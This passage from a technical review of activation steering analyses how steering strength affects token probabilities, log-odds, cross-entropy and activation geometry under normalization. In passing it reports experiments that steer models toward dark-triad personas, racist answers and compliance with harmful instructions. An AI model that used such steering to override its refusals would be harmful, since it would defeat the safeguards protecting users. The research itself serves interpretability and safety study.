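The linear representation hypothesis therefore predicts an S-curve in probability, so finding one doesn't count against it. An S-curve doesn't strongly support the hypothesis either, because other mechanisms can produce the same shape, including sharp thresholds that differ between prompts. A better test is whether the log-odds change linearly with steering strength.

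For the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues draw on earlier findings that each further example in a prompt tells the model less than the one before. They let the evidence from N examples grow as γN^ρ, with ρ below 1. The full model is

log-odds = aα + b + γN^ρ,

with four numbers to fit for each behaviour. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

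N* = [−(aα + b) / γ]^(1/ρ).

With a = 2 and b = −4 from the table, and illustrative values of γ = 1 and ρ = ½, the model needs 16 examples without steering, 4 at α = 1 and none at α = 2. At α = −1, which steers against the behaviour, it needs 36.

Because the effects of steering and the prompt add in log-odds, each can magnify the other's effect on probability. In the same example, one unit of steering raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12 when the prompt contains no examples, but from 0.12 to 0.50 when it contains four. This would fit Braun and colleagues' finding that strong toxicity appeared only when they combined moderate steering with an encouraging prompt.

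### How well the model fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas that the model rarely adopts: the dark triad of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two forms of moral nihilism. Each persona came with 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only made the model say "Yes" more often would not increase the share of answers that matched the persona.

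They tried 33 steering strengths between −10 and 10 and 25 prompt lengths between 0 and 128 examples, with 100 random sequences of examples for each combination, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the logits. They then fitted the model repeatedly, each time leaving out some of the strengths and predicting the results at those strengths. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and predicted and actual values of N* had a correlation of 0.97.

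The fit covers strengths from −3 to 3 for the dark triad and from −1.5 to 1.5 for moral nihilism. Of the 33 strengths, 21 are spaced 0.1 apart between −1 and 1, where Bigelow and colleagues describe the effect as approximately linear even in probability. The fitted data usually included strengths close to each one left out, so the 0.98 is mostly evidence that the model interpolates well. It also reflects how well the model captures the effect of adding examples, not just the effect of steering.

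Predicting the boundary is a more demanding test, because the boundary depends on how steering and examples combine. The predictions held up reasonably well in other models, with correlations of 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The overall fit was about as good in Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), although that model needed far fewer examples to take on a persona. The overall fit was worse for traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science (0.87). In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues think this may be because the concept is represented nonlinearly, the vector is poor, or the model doesn't represent the concept.

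The straight line fails outside the fitted range. At large strengths, the probability of matching the persona drifted towards 0.5, even after long prompts that would otherwise have brought it close to 1. The model could have been guessing, or it could have been always answering "Yes", which would also average 0.5 because "Yes" is the matching answer to half of the questions. In either case, its answer no longer depended on the question's content. The strength at which this happened varied by persona. It was highest for the narcissism vector, which also had the least effect at small strengths, as one would expect if that vector produced a weaker push along the concept for the same α.

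The equation is an ordinary logistic regression on α and N^ρ, so its good fit is better evidence that the effects add in log-odds than that steering changes a prior belief. Any other mechanism that added a constant to the log-odds would fit equally well. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, which can hide sharp thresholds in individual prompts.

The slope a also has to be measured separately for each concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns a direction for each concept during training and uses these directions to make its predictions, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. Even in this model, the same strength moves the logits more for some concepts than for others, because the directions align differently with the unembedding matrix.

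### Deriving the curve from the training data

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the effect of steering on each token from the statistics of the training data, but they have to use a much simpler model. Their unconstrained features model has no layers or normalization. Each context (the text before the next token) has its own activation h, which training can set to any value, and a matrix W turns h into logits. They reason that large models are flexible enough to fit almost any training distribution, so a theory doesn't need to include how the models compute h.

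The data are simplified too, with each token in the vocabulary belonging to exactly one concept and each context containing tokens from only one concept. In one example, the concepts are lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. A token has one fixed probability after any context of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after any other context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

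Finally, they assume that training is perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. This is realistic for the simplified model, which reached a loss of 1.3318 in a test where the theoretical minimum was 1.3317.

The derivation takes three steps. Because the model is linear, adding α times the difference of means to h adds α times the difference between the average logits of the positive and negative contexts. In a perfectly trained model, the logits are the logarithms of the data probabilities, up to a constant that the softmax cancels. The logit of token z therefore changes by αM(z), where

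M(z) = (average log p(z) after positive contexts) − (average log p(z) after negative contexts).

The softmax then turns the addition into a multiplication:

p(z) at strength α = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σₛ p(s) · exp(αM(s)),

where the probabilities on the right are the unsteered ones. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In this dataset, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

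The log-odds between any two tokens z and s change by exactly α(M(z) − M(s)), which is a straight line. The individual probabilities behave less simply. Here is a made-up vocabulary of four words, with a vector that steers towards joy:

| α | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | "happy" (M = 2) | "table" (M = 0) | "sad" (M = −2) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 77.9% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
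| 1 | 2.1% | 15.2% | 80.0% | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 47.9% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 65.6% |
| 3 | 47.8% | 47.6% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 26.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

"Happy" is a joy word, but its probability peaks at about 53% near α = 2.5 and then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. Even "table" becomes more likely at first, reaching 85% near α = 0.5, because it gains some of the probability that "sad" loses.

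The first theorem of Taimeskhanov and colleagues establishes this pattern in general. A token's probability changes at the rate

p(z) · (M(z) − M̄),

where M̄ is the average of M under the model's current probabilities. Steering steadily raises M̄, since it shifts probability towards tokens with high M. Each token therefore gains for as long as its own M is above the average and loses once the average has overtaken it. Tokens with the highest M never stop rising, and tokens with the lowest M never stop falling. All others rise to a single peak and then decline, and tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than those inside it.

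This may explain why the range of useful strengths in the sweeps is narrow. As the strength increases, the concept's words are at first likely and still varied, but then the probability concentrates on very few of them. The peaks also depend on the context, so no single strength suits every prompt.

### The probability of a whole concept

The total probability of the tokens in the target concept never falls as α increases. According to the second theorem, it is a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of a stretched version of α. Tanh is the same S-curve, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The tanh form alone is not very informative, because any probability is an S-shaped function of its own log-odds. The slope of those log-odds is more informative. It equals the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. For the target concept, the slope is always positive and can't exceed the difference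 between the highest and lowest M.

The slope need not be constant, however. For the two joy words together, it is about 2.5 at α = 0, falls to 2.2 at α = 1 and approaches 3 as α grows. So even in this simple model, the log-odds are exactly linear in α for a pair of tokens but only approximately linear for a concept that many tokens can express.

If none of a concept's tokens has the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero at large strengths in both directions. This follows from the formula in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem and from its proof, although their text says that the concept returns to its unsteered probability. The word "table", for example, has almost vanished at α = 5 because other words' logits rose, even though steering never lowered its own. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that an earlier theory, by Park and colleagues, predicted no change for concepts other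 than the target. They suspect that different assumptions explain the disagreement, and suggest that in real models the probability of a concept nearly at right angles to the vector may indeed stay the same.

### The cost of a small push

The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next in a text. Lower is better, and perplexity is its exponential. For small strengths, steering raises it by

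ΔCE ≈ ½ · V · α²,

where V is the variance of M under the unsteered model's predictions, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small push therefore quadruples the harm. In the four-word example V is 0.76, so the cross-entropy rises by about 0.004 at α = 0.1 and by 0.015 at α = 0.2.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades the model's overall performance. This depends on the assumption of perfect training. At α = 0, the slope of the cross-entropy is

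(average M under the model's predictions) − (average M of the tokens that actually follow).

In a perfectly trained model, the two averages are equal, so the slope is zero. Since the curve bends upwards, steering in either direction then increases cross-entropy. An imperfect model may give the concept's words too little probability, which makes the slope negative, so a little steering towards the concept would improve its predictions. For example, with a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 1, cross-entropy would change by −0.1α + 0.5α², which is a decrease for any strength between 0 and 0.2.

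The choice of text matters for the same reason. The theorem concerns performance on text like the training data, where the concept appears no more often than usual. A vector for medical language could well improve predictions on medical articles while worsening them on everything else.

### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions by steering eleven real transformers, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy.

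They took the eight most probable next tokens at α = 200 and traced each token's probability back to zero strength. Most of the probabilities rose and then fell as strength increased, and a few kept rising. Because the tokens were chosen for being probable at an extreme strength, they are poor evidence about tokens that peak early and disappear. When middle or late layers were steered, the tokens mostly fit the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. In early layers, probabilities also rose and fell, but often for unrelated words.

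The simplified model applies best to steering at the last layer. There, the researchers found, as the model predicts, that the tokens with the highest M dominate at high strength. The prediction generally failed at intermediate layers, where the rest of the network still has to process the added vector.

The evidence for the S-curve is more mixed. At each strength, the steered model generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the prediction only "partially verified (more often true than false)" in their appendix. Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the concept of lying gave less clean curves than joy. In some ranges of strength, the most probable token was a punctuation mark, and the text drifted away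 from the concept.

They traced one failure to the judge. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of that rise. The correction is plausible, but they made it after seeing a curve that disagreed with the theory, and they report it for only a couple of cases. Three judge models trained to follow instructions gave similar S-curves, while a small one without that training gave unreliable curves.

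The original judge prompt also helps explain why these curves differ from the inverted U that Bas and Novak found for trait scores. The judge was instructed to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. A model that only repeats "happiness" would pass, so the score can stay high after the text has become incoherent.

The cross-entropy results agree best with the theory. On a million tokens of web text, the curve was U-shaped around zero in every model. Imperfect training could put the minimum slightly to one side of zero, which could be hard to see in such plots. The theory fails at large strengths. In the simplified model, cross-entropy would keep rising in proportion to α, but in the real models it levelled off because normalization limits how far a large push can change the output.

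### Earlier versions of the same curve

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had already derived an S-curve as a lower bound. They score behaviour as B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which runs from −1 to 1. Their proof makes two assumptions about the final activation, just before the unembedding matrix. Its change has a length proportional to the strength, λα, and the direction of that change separates all aligned answers from all misaligned ones by a margin of at least Δ. Every aligned answer then gains at least Δλα in log-odds over every misaligned one, and

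B ≥ tanh(Δλα/2 + artanh(B₀)),

where B₀ is the unsteered score and artanh is the inverse of tanh. (The main text prints Δλ in place of Δλ/2, but the proof gives the half.) With Δλ = 2 and the starting probability of 0.02 from the opening example, the bound runs through about −0.96, −0.76, 0, 0.76 and 0.96, which is the same curve on a different scale.

Wolf and colleagues infer that a large enough steering strength guarantees an aligned answer to any adversarial prompt. But they assume and observe only at small strengths that the final activation changes in proportion to the strength. If it stops changing proportionally before B gets close to 1, the guarantee no longer applies.

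Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version towards harmful and racist ones. In all four cases, B followed a tanh curve. The fitted values of Δλ were between 0.5 and 3, whereas a separate estimate from the final activations gave only 0.1 to 0.4. The theorem gives a lower bound, so a steeper curve doesn't contradict it, but the measured separation between answers evidently doesn't predict the curve's steepness. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to estimating this separation over the whole range of strengths, when most of the change in behaviour happens within a narrower range.

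Their experiment on harmful instructions is a real example of sharp thresholds averaging into a smooth curve. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the answer to each instruction flips all at once when compliance becomes more likely than refusal. The curve was gradual only because the 100 instructions flipped at different strengths, and the softmax did not directly affect its shape.

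Wolf and colleagues reach a quadratic law for the side effects of steering, by a different argument from that of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. They treat the effect of steering on unrelated questions as random noise in the logits of the most likely answers. Their bound on the probability of the correct answer therefore falls in proportion to α² at first. On four-option multiple-choice tests, performance fell roughly this way near zero and approached 25%, the rate for guessing, at large strengths. At a strength of 2.5, behaviour had changed considerably in every case, while performance on these tests had fallen only moderately.

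Small pushes have an advantage when the benefit grows linearly and the harm grows quadratically, but that advantage depends on the behaviour's starting probability. At a probability of 0.02, the benefit grows at a fourteenth of its maximum rate, so the harm catches up much sooner. Wolf and colleagues similarly note that if B₀ is very close to −1, the strength has to increase before the linear effect appears.

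Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) used both shapes as working assumptions in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*. They wanted a single score for how well a vector steers, but their raw measurements were too noisy at high strengths. Based on what they saw in Llama 2 and Mistral models, they fitted a tanh curve to the change in concept probability and a curve proportional to α² to the logarithm of perplexity. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that their own theorem supports the quadratic curve only when α is close to zero.

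Von Rütte and colleagues also scaled the activation back to its original length after adding αv, because they found this important in practice. With this rescaling, a large α can at most turn the activation to point along v. This limit could flatten the top of the curve regardless of the softmax, so their observations are weaker evidence for an S-curve under plain addition.

### From single tokens to whole responses

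All of these theories describe one token or one answer, whereas most sweeps score complete responses. If a concept word has a chance p of appearing at each of n tokens, independently each time, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Over 100 tokens, a chance of 0.001 per token gives a 10% chance of at least one occurrence, and a chance of 0.01 per token gives 63%. Raising the per-token probability by less than one percentage point therefore raises the response-level score by more than fifty.

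If the log-odds per token rise by 2 per unit of α, as in the opening example, this change takes just under 1.2 units of strength. The response-level score reaches 50% about 2.5 units before the token probability does. Its curve is also somewhat steeper, rising from 10% to 90% over about 1.5 units instead of 2.2. Longer responses move the curve further left, so an experiment's length limit can change the strength at which steering appears to begin.

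Real tokens are not independent, because the model conditions each one on the text so far. Once a response has mentioned joy, further joyful words become more likely. This doesn't affect the chance of at least one mention, which depends only on the text before the first mention. But it would make a score for how strongly a response expresses the concept rise more steeply with steering strength, since one early word could make joyful words more likely throughout the rest of the text.

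The number of samples also limits what a sweep can detect at low strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 384 completions at each strength, so the expected number of hits is below one until the chance of a hit per response exceeds 0.26%. For 100-token responses, that is about one concept word in 38,000 tokens.

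## How normalization turns addition into something close to rotation

In the simplified models of steering, increasing the steering strength can always raise the log-odds further, because those models leave out normalization. In a real transformer, every block and the unembedding matrix take a normalized copy of the activation as input. With RMSNorm, doubling the activation doesn't change this copy, which depends only on the activation's direction, so a steering vector can affect the next block only by rotating the activation.

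### The angle that a push produces

Let v have length 1, so that α is the length of the push. Let r be the length of the activation h, and let c be its concept score, the cosine of the angle between h and v. We can split h into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

h = rc·v + r√(1 − c²)·u,

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Steering changes the part along v from rc to rc + α and leaves the perpendicular part alone. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is √(r² + 2αrc + α²). The new concept score is the part along v divided by this length:

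c′ = (rc + α) / √(r² + 2αrc + α²).

Dividing top and bottom by r leaves only the relative strength, k = α/r:

c′ = (c + k) / √(1 + 2ck + k²).

In the simplest case, the activation has no component along v, so c = 0. Steering turns it towards v by an angle of arctan(k), and its new concept score is k/√(1 + k²). The perpendicular part, which is everything the activation contained before steering, still has length r, but the whole activation is now √(1 + k²) times as long. Normalization therefore shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + k²) of its former size.

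| Relative strength k | Turn towards v | New concept score | Share of the original content that survives normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63.4° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 78.7° | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The effect saturates because steering can turn the activation toward v but never past it. If the activation starts perpendicular to v, a push as long as the activation (k = 1) turns it by 45°. Doubling the push adds only 18°, and going from k = 2 to k = 5 adds another 15°. That leaves 11°, which no finite push can fully cover.

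The prompt's contribution shrinks for the same reason. Take two prompts whose activations have the same length and are at right angles to each other and to v. After steering, the cosine of the angle between them is k²/(1 + k²), so the normalized activations become more alike as k grows. The angle falls from 90° without steering to 60° at k = 1, 37° at k = 2 and 16° at k = 5. The surviving share is a ratio of lengths and doesn't measure how much information is lost. At k = 2, a later block could still recover the difference between the prompts if its weights were sensitive enough to a signal less than half the usual size.

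This geometry does not explain why many measured curves start flat. The concept score rises with k at the rate

(1 − c²) / (1 + 2ck + k²)^(3/2),

which for c = 0 is highest at k = 0. A slow start requires an activation that points away from v. With c = −0.9, for example, the rate is 0.19 at first and climbs to 2.3 at k = 0.9. An activation would have to point almost directly away from the concept to produce a delay that large, so the flat start probably comes mostly from the softmax or from thresholds in later layers.

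The starting angle also makes positive and negative steering unequal. An activation with c = 0.5 is 60° from v. A push of k = 1 turns it 30° towards v, but the same push in the opposite direction turns it 60° away. With c = −0.5, the larger turn is towards v. Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying a persona broke the text at smaller strengths than suppressing it. This asymmetry would fit their finding if the unsteered activations pointed partly away from the persona vectors.

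Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, solve the equation in the other direction. To bring an activation to a chosen concept score t, the strength has to be

α = r · (t√(1 − c²) / √(1 − t²) − c).

Starting from c = 0, reaching a concept score of 0.5 requires a relative strength of 0.58, while 0.7 requires 0.98, 0.9 requires 2.06 and 0.99 requires 7.0. Because the score depends on both r and c, each token needs its own α to reach a given score, and a fixed α turns different tokens' activations by different angles. In Qwen3-1.7B, activations are shorter on generated tokens than on prompt tokens, so adding a vector of length 1000 at right angles to the activation would turn it by 32° for the average prompt token and 50° for the average generated token.

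### How turning bends the straight line in log-odds

Suppose we steer at the very end of the network, where only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix remain. Let A be the log-odds between a concept word and a neutral word without steering, and let B be what they would be if the activation pointed exactly along v. For an activation at right angles to v, RMSNorm gives

Norm(h + αv) = (Norm(h) + k·Norm(v)) / √(1 + k²).

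The unembedding matrix acts linearly on this, so the log-odds are

(A + kB) / √(1 + k²).

Without the square root, this would be the straight line that the simplified models predict. With A = −4 and B = 6, the two compare as follows:

| k | Log-odds on the straight line | Log-odds with normalization | Probability with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
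| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 26 | 5.1 | 0.99 |

The line and the curve differ by 0.5% at k = 0.1 and by about 11% at k = 0.5. This is why Bigelow and colleagues could find a good linear fit at moderate strengths in models that normalize at every layer. Beyond k = 1 the gap grows quickly, and the log-odds level off at B, which is 6 here.

Normalization can also reverse the effect of steering, which the softmax cannot do by itself. If A is positive, the log-odds peak at k = B/A and then fall. With A = 4 and B = 1, they rise slightly to 4.12 at k = 0.25, then fall to 2.7 at k = 2 and approach 1 at very large strengths. They fall because the steering vector dilutes an activation that favoured the concept word more strongly than the vector does. This can happen only when the concept word is already the more likely one without steering. Most coefficient sweeps start with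 behaviour that the model rarely shows, so the inverted U in those sweeps needs another explanation.

### Mean subtraction and learned gains

*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) splits LayerNorm into a linear projection, a nonlinear scaling and a learned map that applies the gains and biases. The projection subtracts the mean, which removes the activation's component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). The scaling then gives the result a length of √d, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows.

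Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, any part of the steering vector that lies along the all-ones vector has no effect on its output. For example, adding 10 to every entry of (1, 3, 5, 7) leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged. RMSNorm's output changes from (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53) to (0.78, 0.92, 1.06, 1.20), so the differences between entries shrink to about a third of their size. The angle formula still works for LayerNorm if one first subtracts the mean from both h and v, then calculates r, c and the length of the push from the results.

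*Traveling Words* (2023) describes LayerNorm as putting every activation on a sphere, after which the learned gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid and the biases shift its centre. The stretching changes angles. Suppose that h lies along an axis with a gain of 1 and v along an axis with a gain of 3. A push of k = 1 turns the activation by 45°, but the gains increase that angle to 72° in the normalized copy. If the two gains were swapped, the angle would be only 18°. Every normalization step has its own gains, so the same push can produce a different angle at each step.

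The gains do not remove the saturation, however. They multiply each entry by a fixed number, so one can fold them into the weights that multiply the copy, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does for RMSNorm. The copy then lies on a sphere of radius √d, where the angle formula holds exactly.

### The skip connection keeps the raw length

The skip connection carries the raw activation past each block at its full length. Adding a steering vector k times as long as the activation, at right angles to it, makes the residual stream √(1 + k²) times as long as before. The later blocks' outputs don't grow to match, because each block receives a copy of the activation normalized to the usual size.

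The same output from a later block therefore turns the activation less after steering. Suppose the activation has length 10 and a later block adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. Without steering, this addition turns the activation by 11.3°. Steering with k = 2 increases the activation's length to 22.4, so an addition of the same length turns it by only 5.1°. With k = 5, the turn is 2.2°.

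This arithmetic applies to any addition to the residual stream. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses it to design new networks in which every activation keeps a constant length. The paper shows that adding an update at right angles to an activation and then restoring the original length rotates the activation toward the update. The angle is the arctangent of the update's relative length, meaning its length divided by the activation's. The paper contrasts this with a rotation whose angle in radians equals the relative length and so never saturates. The two rotations are nearly the same for small updates. A relative length of 0.1 gives 5.71° for the first and 5.73° for the second, while a relative length of 1 gives 45° and 57°.

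Zhang and colleagues also note that deeper layers contribute progressively less in transformers that normalize each block's input, as most models in this literature do. Activations in these models tend to grow longer with depth, which by the same arithmetic would make each new addition count for less. Adding a long steering vector similarly reduces the effect of every later layer.

Addition and rotation both turn the activation, but addition also weakens the later layers relative to what the stream already contains. This makes it harder for those layers to cancel the push and to do their normal work, such as bringing in information from other tokens. We can't tell from the geometry alone which of these matters more for the text.

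To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters at three quarters of their depth, turning each activation to the same concept score and then varying only its length. At a concept score of 0.7, lengthening the activations by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping their original length. Scores on the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested.

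They hypothesize that a longer activation has more capacity, so the concept displaces less of the other information. But the activations point in the same direction at both lengths, so the next block receives the same normalized input. The difference can only arise because the skip connection adds later outputs to a longer stream, where they count for less. Perhaps the later layers respond badly to an activation that has turned so far, and a longer stream dilutes their response. The experiment shows that length affects the output even though normalization removes it from each block's input, but it doesn't test this explanation.

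In another comparison, Aparin and Gaintseva found that length had little effect. They added a fixed αv to every token, with and without rescaling each activation to its original length, and the two versions had similar task scores and perplexity. One difference between the experiments is that a fixed α barely turns very long activations, whereas a fixed concept score requires turning every activation by whatever angle reaches that score. Fixing the score may therefore make the text more fragile and length more important, but the results do not settle whether it does.

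### Addition as a restricted rotation

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that adding a vector is a special case of rotation. They work in the plane that contains the activation h and the concept direction v. If θ is the angle between h and v, then after the addition

tan θ′ = (length of h's perpendicular part) / (h·v + α).

The perpendicular part doesn't change, so α alone determines the new angle. As α grows, θ′ approaches 0°, where the activation points along v, and as α becomes very negative, θ′ approaches 180°. All possible strengths therefore cover less than half a circle, while a rotation can cover the full circle, including the half beyond v. Directional ablation, which removes the activation's component along v, always leaves the activation at 90° to v. Vu and Nguyen conclude that their method, which rotates activations to any chosen angle, includes both addition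 and directional ablation.

They base this on the claim that models represent concepts by direction and not by magnitude, and there is good evidence for that claim. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from raw activations, from activations scaled to length 1 and from the lengths alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a truthfulness dataset, accuracy was 81.6% with raw activations, 81.1% with scaled activations and 53.8% with lengths alone. On a dataset of film reviews, the corresponding figures were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. Guessing would give about 50%, so almost all of the usable information about these concepts was in the direction. The classifiers can't show whether length affects how the model later uses an activation, but the perplexity results suggest that it does.

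The skip connection limits the equivalence between addition and rotation. Vu and Nguyen derive it by assuming that activation lengths are fixed, and they acknowledge that real models keep lengths only roughly stable, which makes addition an approximate rotation. But their equations for a transformer block add each output to the raw activation, whose length the push has changed. A rotation would leave this length at r, while adding a push at right angles to the activation makes it 0.5% longer at k = 0.1, 41% longer at k = 1 and five times as long at k = 5. Apart from the effect of the gains, the equivalence is exact for the normalized copy that the next block reads. For the residual stream as a whole, it is close only when the push is short compared with the activation.

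Their method also rotates the normalized copies, just before each attention and feed-forward block, instead of changing the raw activation as ordinary steering does. The stream then changes only through the blocks' outputs. Adding αv to the stream once has a more direct effect, because the vector itself stays in the stream up to the final normalization. Even so, when Vu and Nguyen tuned both methods for the same plane and steered at every layer, addition and rotation got identical scores on one test of harmful compliance in all six models, as one would expect if tuning had brought both to similar angles.

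Addition also differs from a single fixed rotation because it turns each activation in its own plane and by its own angle, which brings the activations closer together. A fixed rotation would preserve the angles between them, so two activations that were 90° apart would stay 90° apart. A rotation that sends every activation to the same target angle can also bring them closer together, so the loss of contrast between prompts isn't unique to addition.

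### What happens at very large strengths

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what the output approaches as α grows without limit. They write the steered logits as y(α) = Norm(h + αv + R(α))Wᵀ, where R(α) is the response of the later layers. The proof depends on showing that R(α) stays bounded.

Each block takes as input a normalized copy, which lies on the same sphere or ellipsoid however long the added vector is. Attention takes weighted averages of linear functions of such copies, with weights that add up to 1, so its output is bounded. A feed-forward network is a continuous function of one copy, so its output is bounded too. Since the number of layers is finite, the total R(α) has a bound that doesn't depend on α.

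The push αv has no such limit. Dividing the whole sum by α gives

v + (h + R(α))/α,

and the second term shrinks to zero. For positive α, dividing by α doesn't change the normalized result, so

y(α) → Norm(v)Wᵀ as α → +∞.

For negative α the same argument gives Norm(−v)Wᵀ. The activation h no longer appears, so the model assigns the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. The proof assumes that v is nonzero and is added at every position. With LayerNorm, v also can't be a multiple of the all-ones vector, because the mean subtraction would remove it.

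In the simplified model, the differences between logits keep growing as steering gets stronger, until the most favoured token has all the probability. In a real transformer, the logits approach fixed values, so the most favoured token's probability levels off below 1. With RMSNorm, reversing the sign of v reverses the sign of these values, so the tokens that strong positive steering makes most likely become the least likely under strong negative steering.

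In the limit of large steering strength, the unembedding matrix acts on the direction of v alone, and the later layers' outputs have no effect. This may explain why strong steering in early layers often made words unrelated to the concept more likely. An early-layer vector may represent joy only in a form that later layers must process before the unembedding matrix can map it to joyful words.

The limit also accounts for two earlier results at high steering strengths. In the persona tests by Bigelow and colleagues, the probability that a strongly steered answer matched the persona drifted towards 0.5, the average for any output that ignores the question. Wolf and colleagues saw scores on four-option tests approach 25%, which a model would get by choosing the same letter for every question if the correct letters were evenly spread.

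Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the limit to explain why cross-entropy levelled off in their tests on web text. The plateau appears at large positive and negative strengths for nine concepts, with steering in early, middle and late layers. If the model assigns token t the same probability q(t) after every context, the cross-entropy is

−Σₜ f(t) · log q(t),

where f(t) is the frequency of the token in the text. Nothing in this expression depends on α any more. It is lowest when q equals f, and a model that mostly predicts words for joy or cruelty is far from that, so the plateau can be much higher than the cross-entropy of a model that merely knows how common each word is.

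The plateau is good evidence that normalization limits the effect of steering, because the simplified model predicts none. It is weaker evidence that the output no longer depends on the prompt, because an average can stay level while individual predictions vary. Comparing the next-token probabilities for different prompts at the same large α would test that dependence directly.

The strength needed to approach the limit depends on the length of h + R(α), not just the length of h. Suppose h has length 10 at the steered layer, and the later layers add enough to bring h + R(α) to length 50. A push of length 10 at right angles to h turns the activation by 45° for the next block. At the final normalization, the same push turns it by only about 11°, if the push is still at right angles to the rest. The output can therefore be much further from its limit than the push's length relative to h would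 suggest.

Text usually breaks down long before that point. In the Eiffel Tower sweep, the model began to mention the tower and lose fluency at k ≈ 0.5, where a push at right angles turns the activation by 27° and leaves 89% of its original content. In bamdad's test of formality, Qwen's output degenerated once k rose above about 0.055. A single push of this size turns an activation by about 3° and leaves more than 99.8% of its original content, so dilution can't have broken the text. Either the later layers react sharply to a small turn, or the average activation length is very different from a typical token's. A few extremely long activations could raise the average so much that most tokens received a far larger relative push than the reported k.

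## Measurements of activation norms across layers, tokens and models

An activation's norm, or length, determines how much a steering vector of a given size can change the activation's direction. The norm varies between layers, tokens and models, in some cases by a factor of several hundred.

### Growth from layer to layer

In 2023, two researchers ran dozens of short texts through GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, and recorded the length of each token's activation at every layer, leaving out the first token. Between layers 5 and 41, the length grew exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer, so an activation became about five times as long over those 36 layers.

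The residual stream is a running sum, so its length grows exponentially only if later layers add longer vectors. If every layer added a vector of the same length, the sum would grow in proportion to the number of layers when the vectors all pointed the same way, and with the square root of that number when each was at right angles to the sum so far. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer has to add a vector 4.5% as long as the stream if the two point the same way, and about 30% as long if they are at right angles.

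The researchers found that the outputs of both attention and the feed-forward networks grew at about this rate, and they traced part of the growth to the weights. The attention weights grew at a similar rate from layer to layer. When they fed random vectors of a standard size into the feed-forward networks, the outputs also grew at that rate in layers 30 to 43. This is only rough evidence, because the random vectors produced much larger outputs than real activations do.

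The researchers guessed that training produces this growth because of LayerNorm. To cancel an old feature, a later block has to add exactly the opposite vector, but the block reads a normalized copy of the stream, which lacks the feature's original length. It is easier to make new features 4.5% larger, so that old ones gradually count for less. Cancellation does seem possible, though, since activations in some other models they measured got shorter over some layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead interprets the growth as a code for each layer's depth, which the model learns through the gains of its RMSNorm steps.

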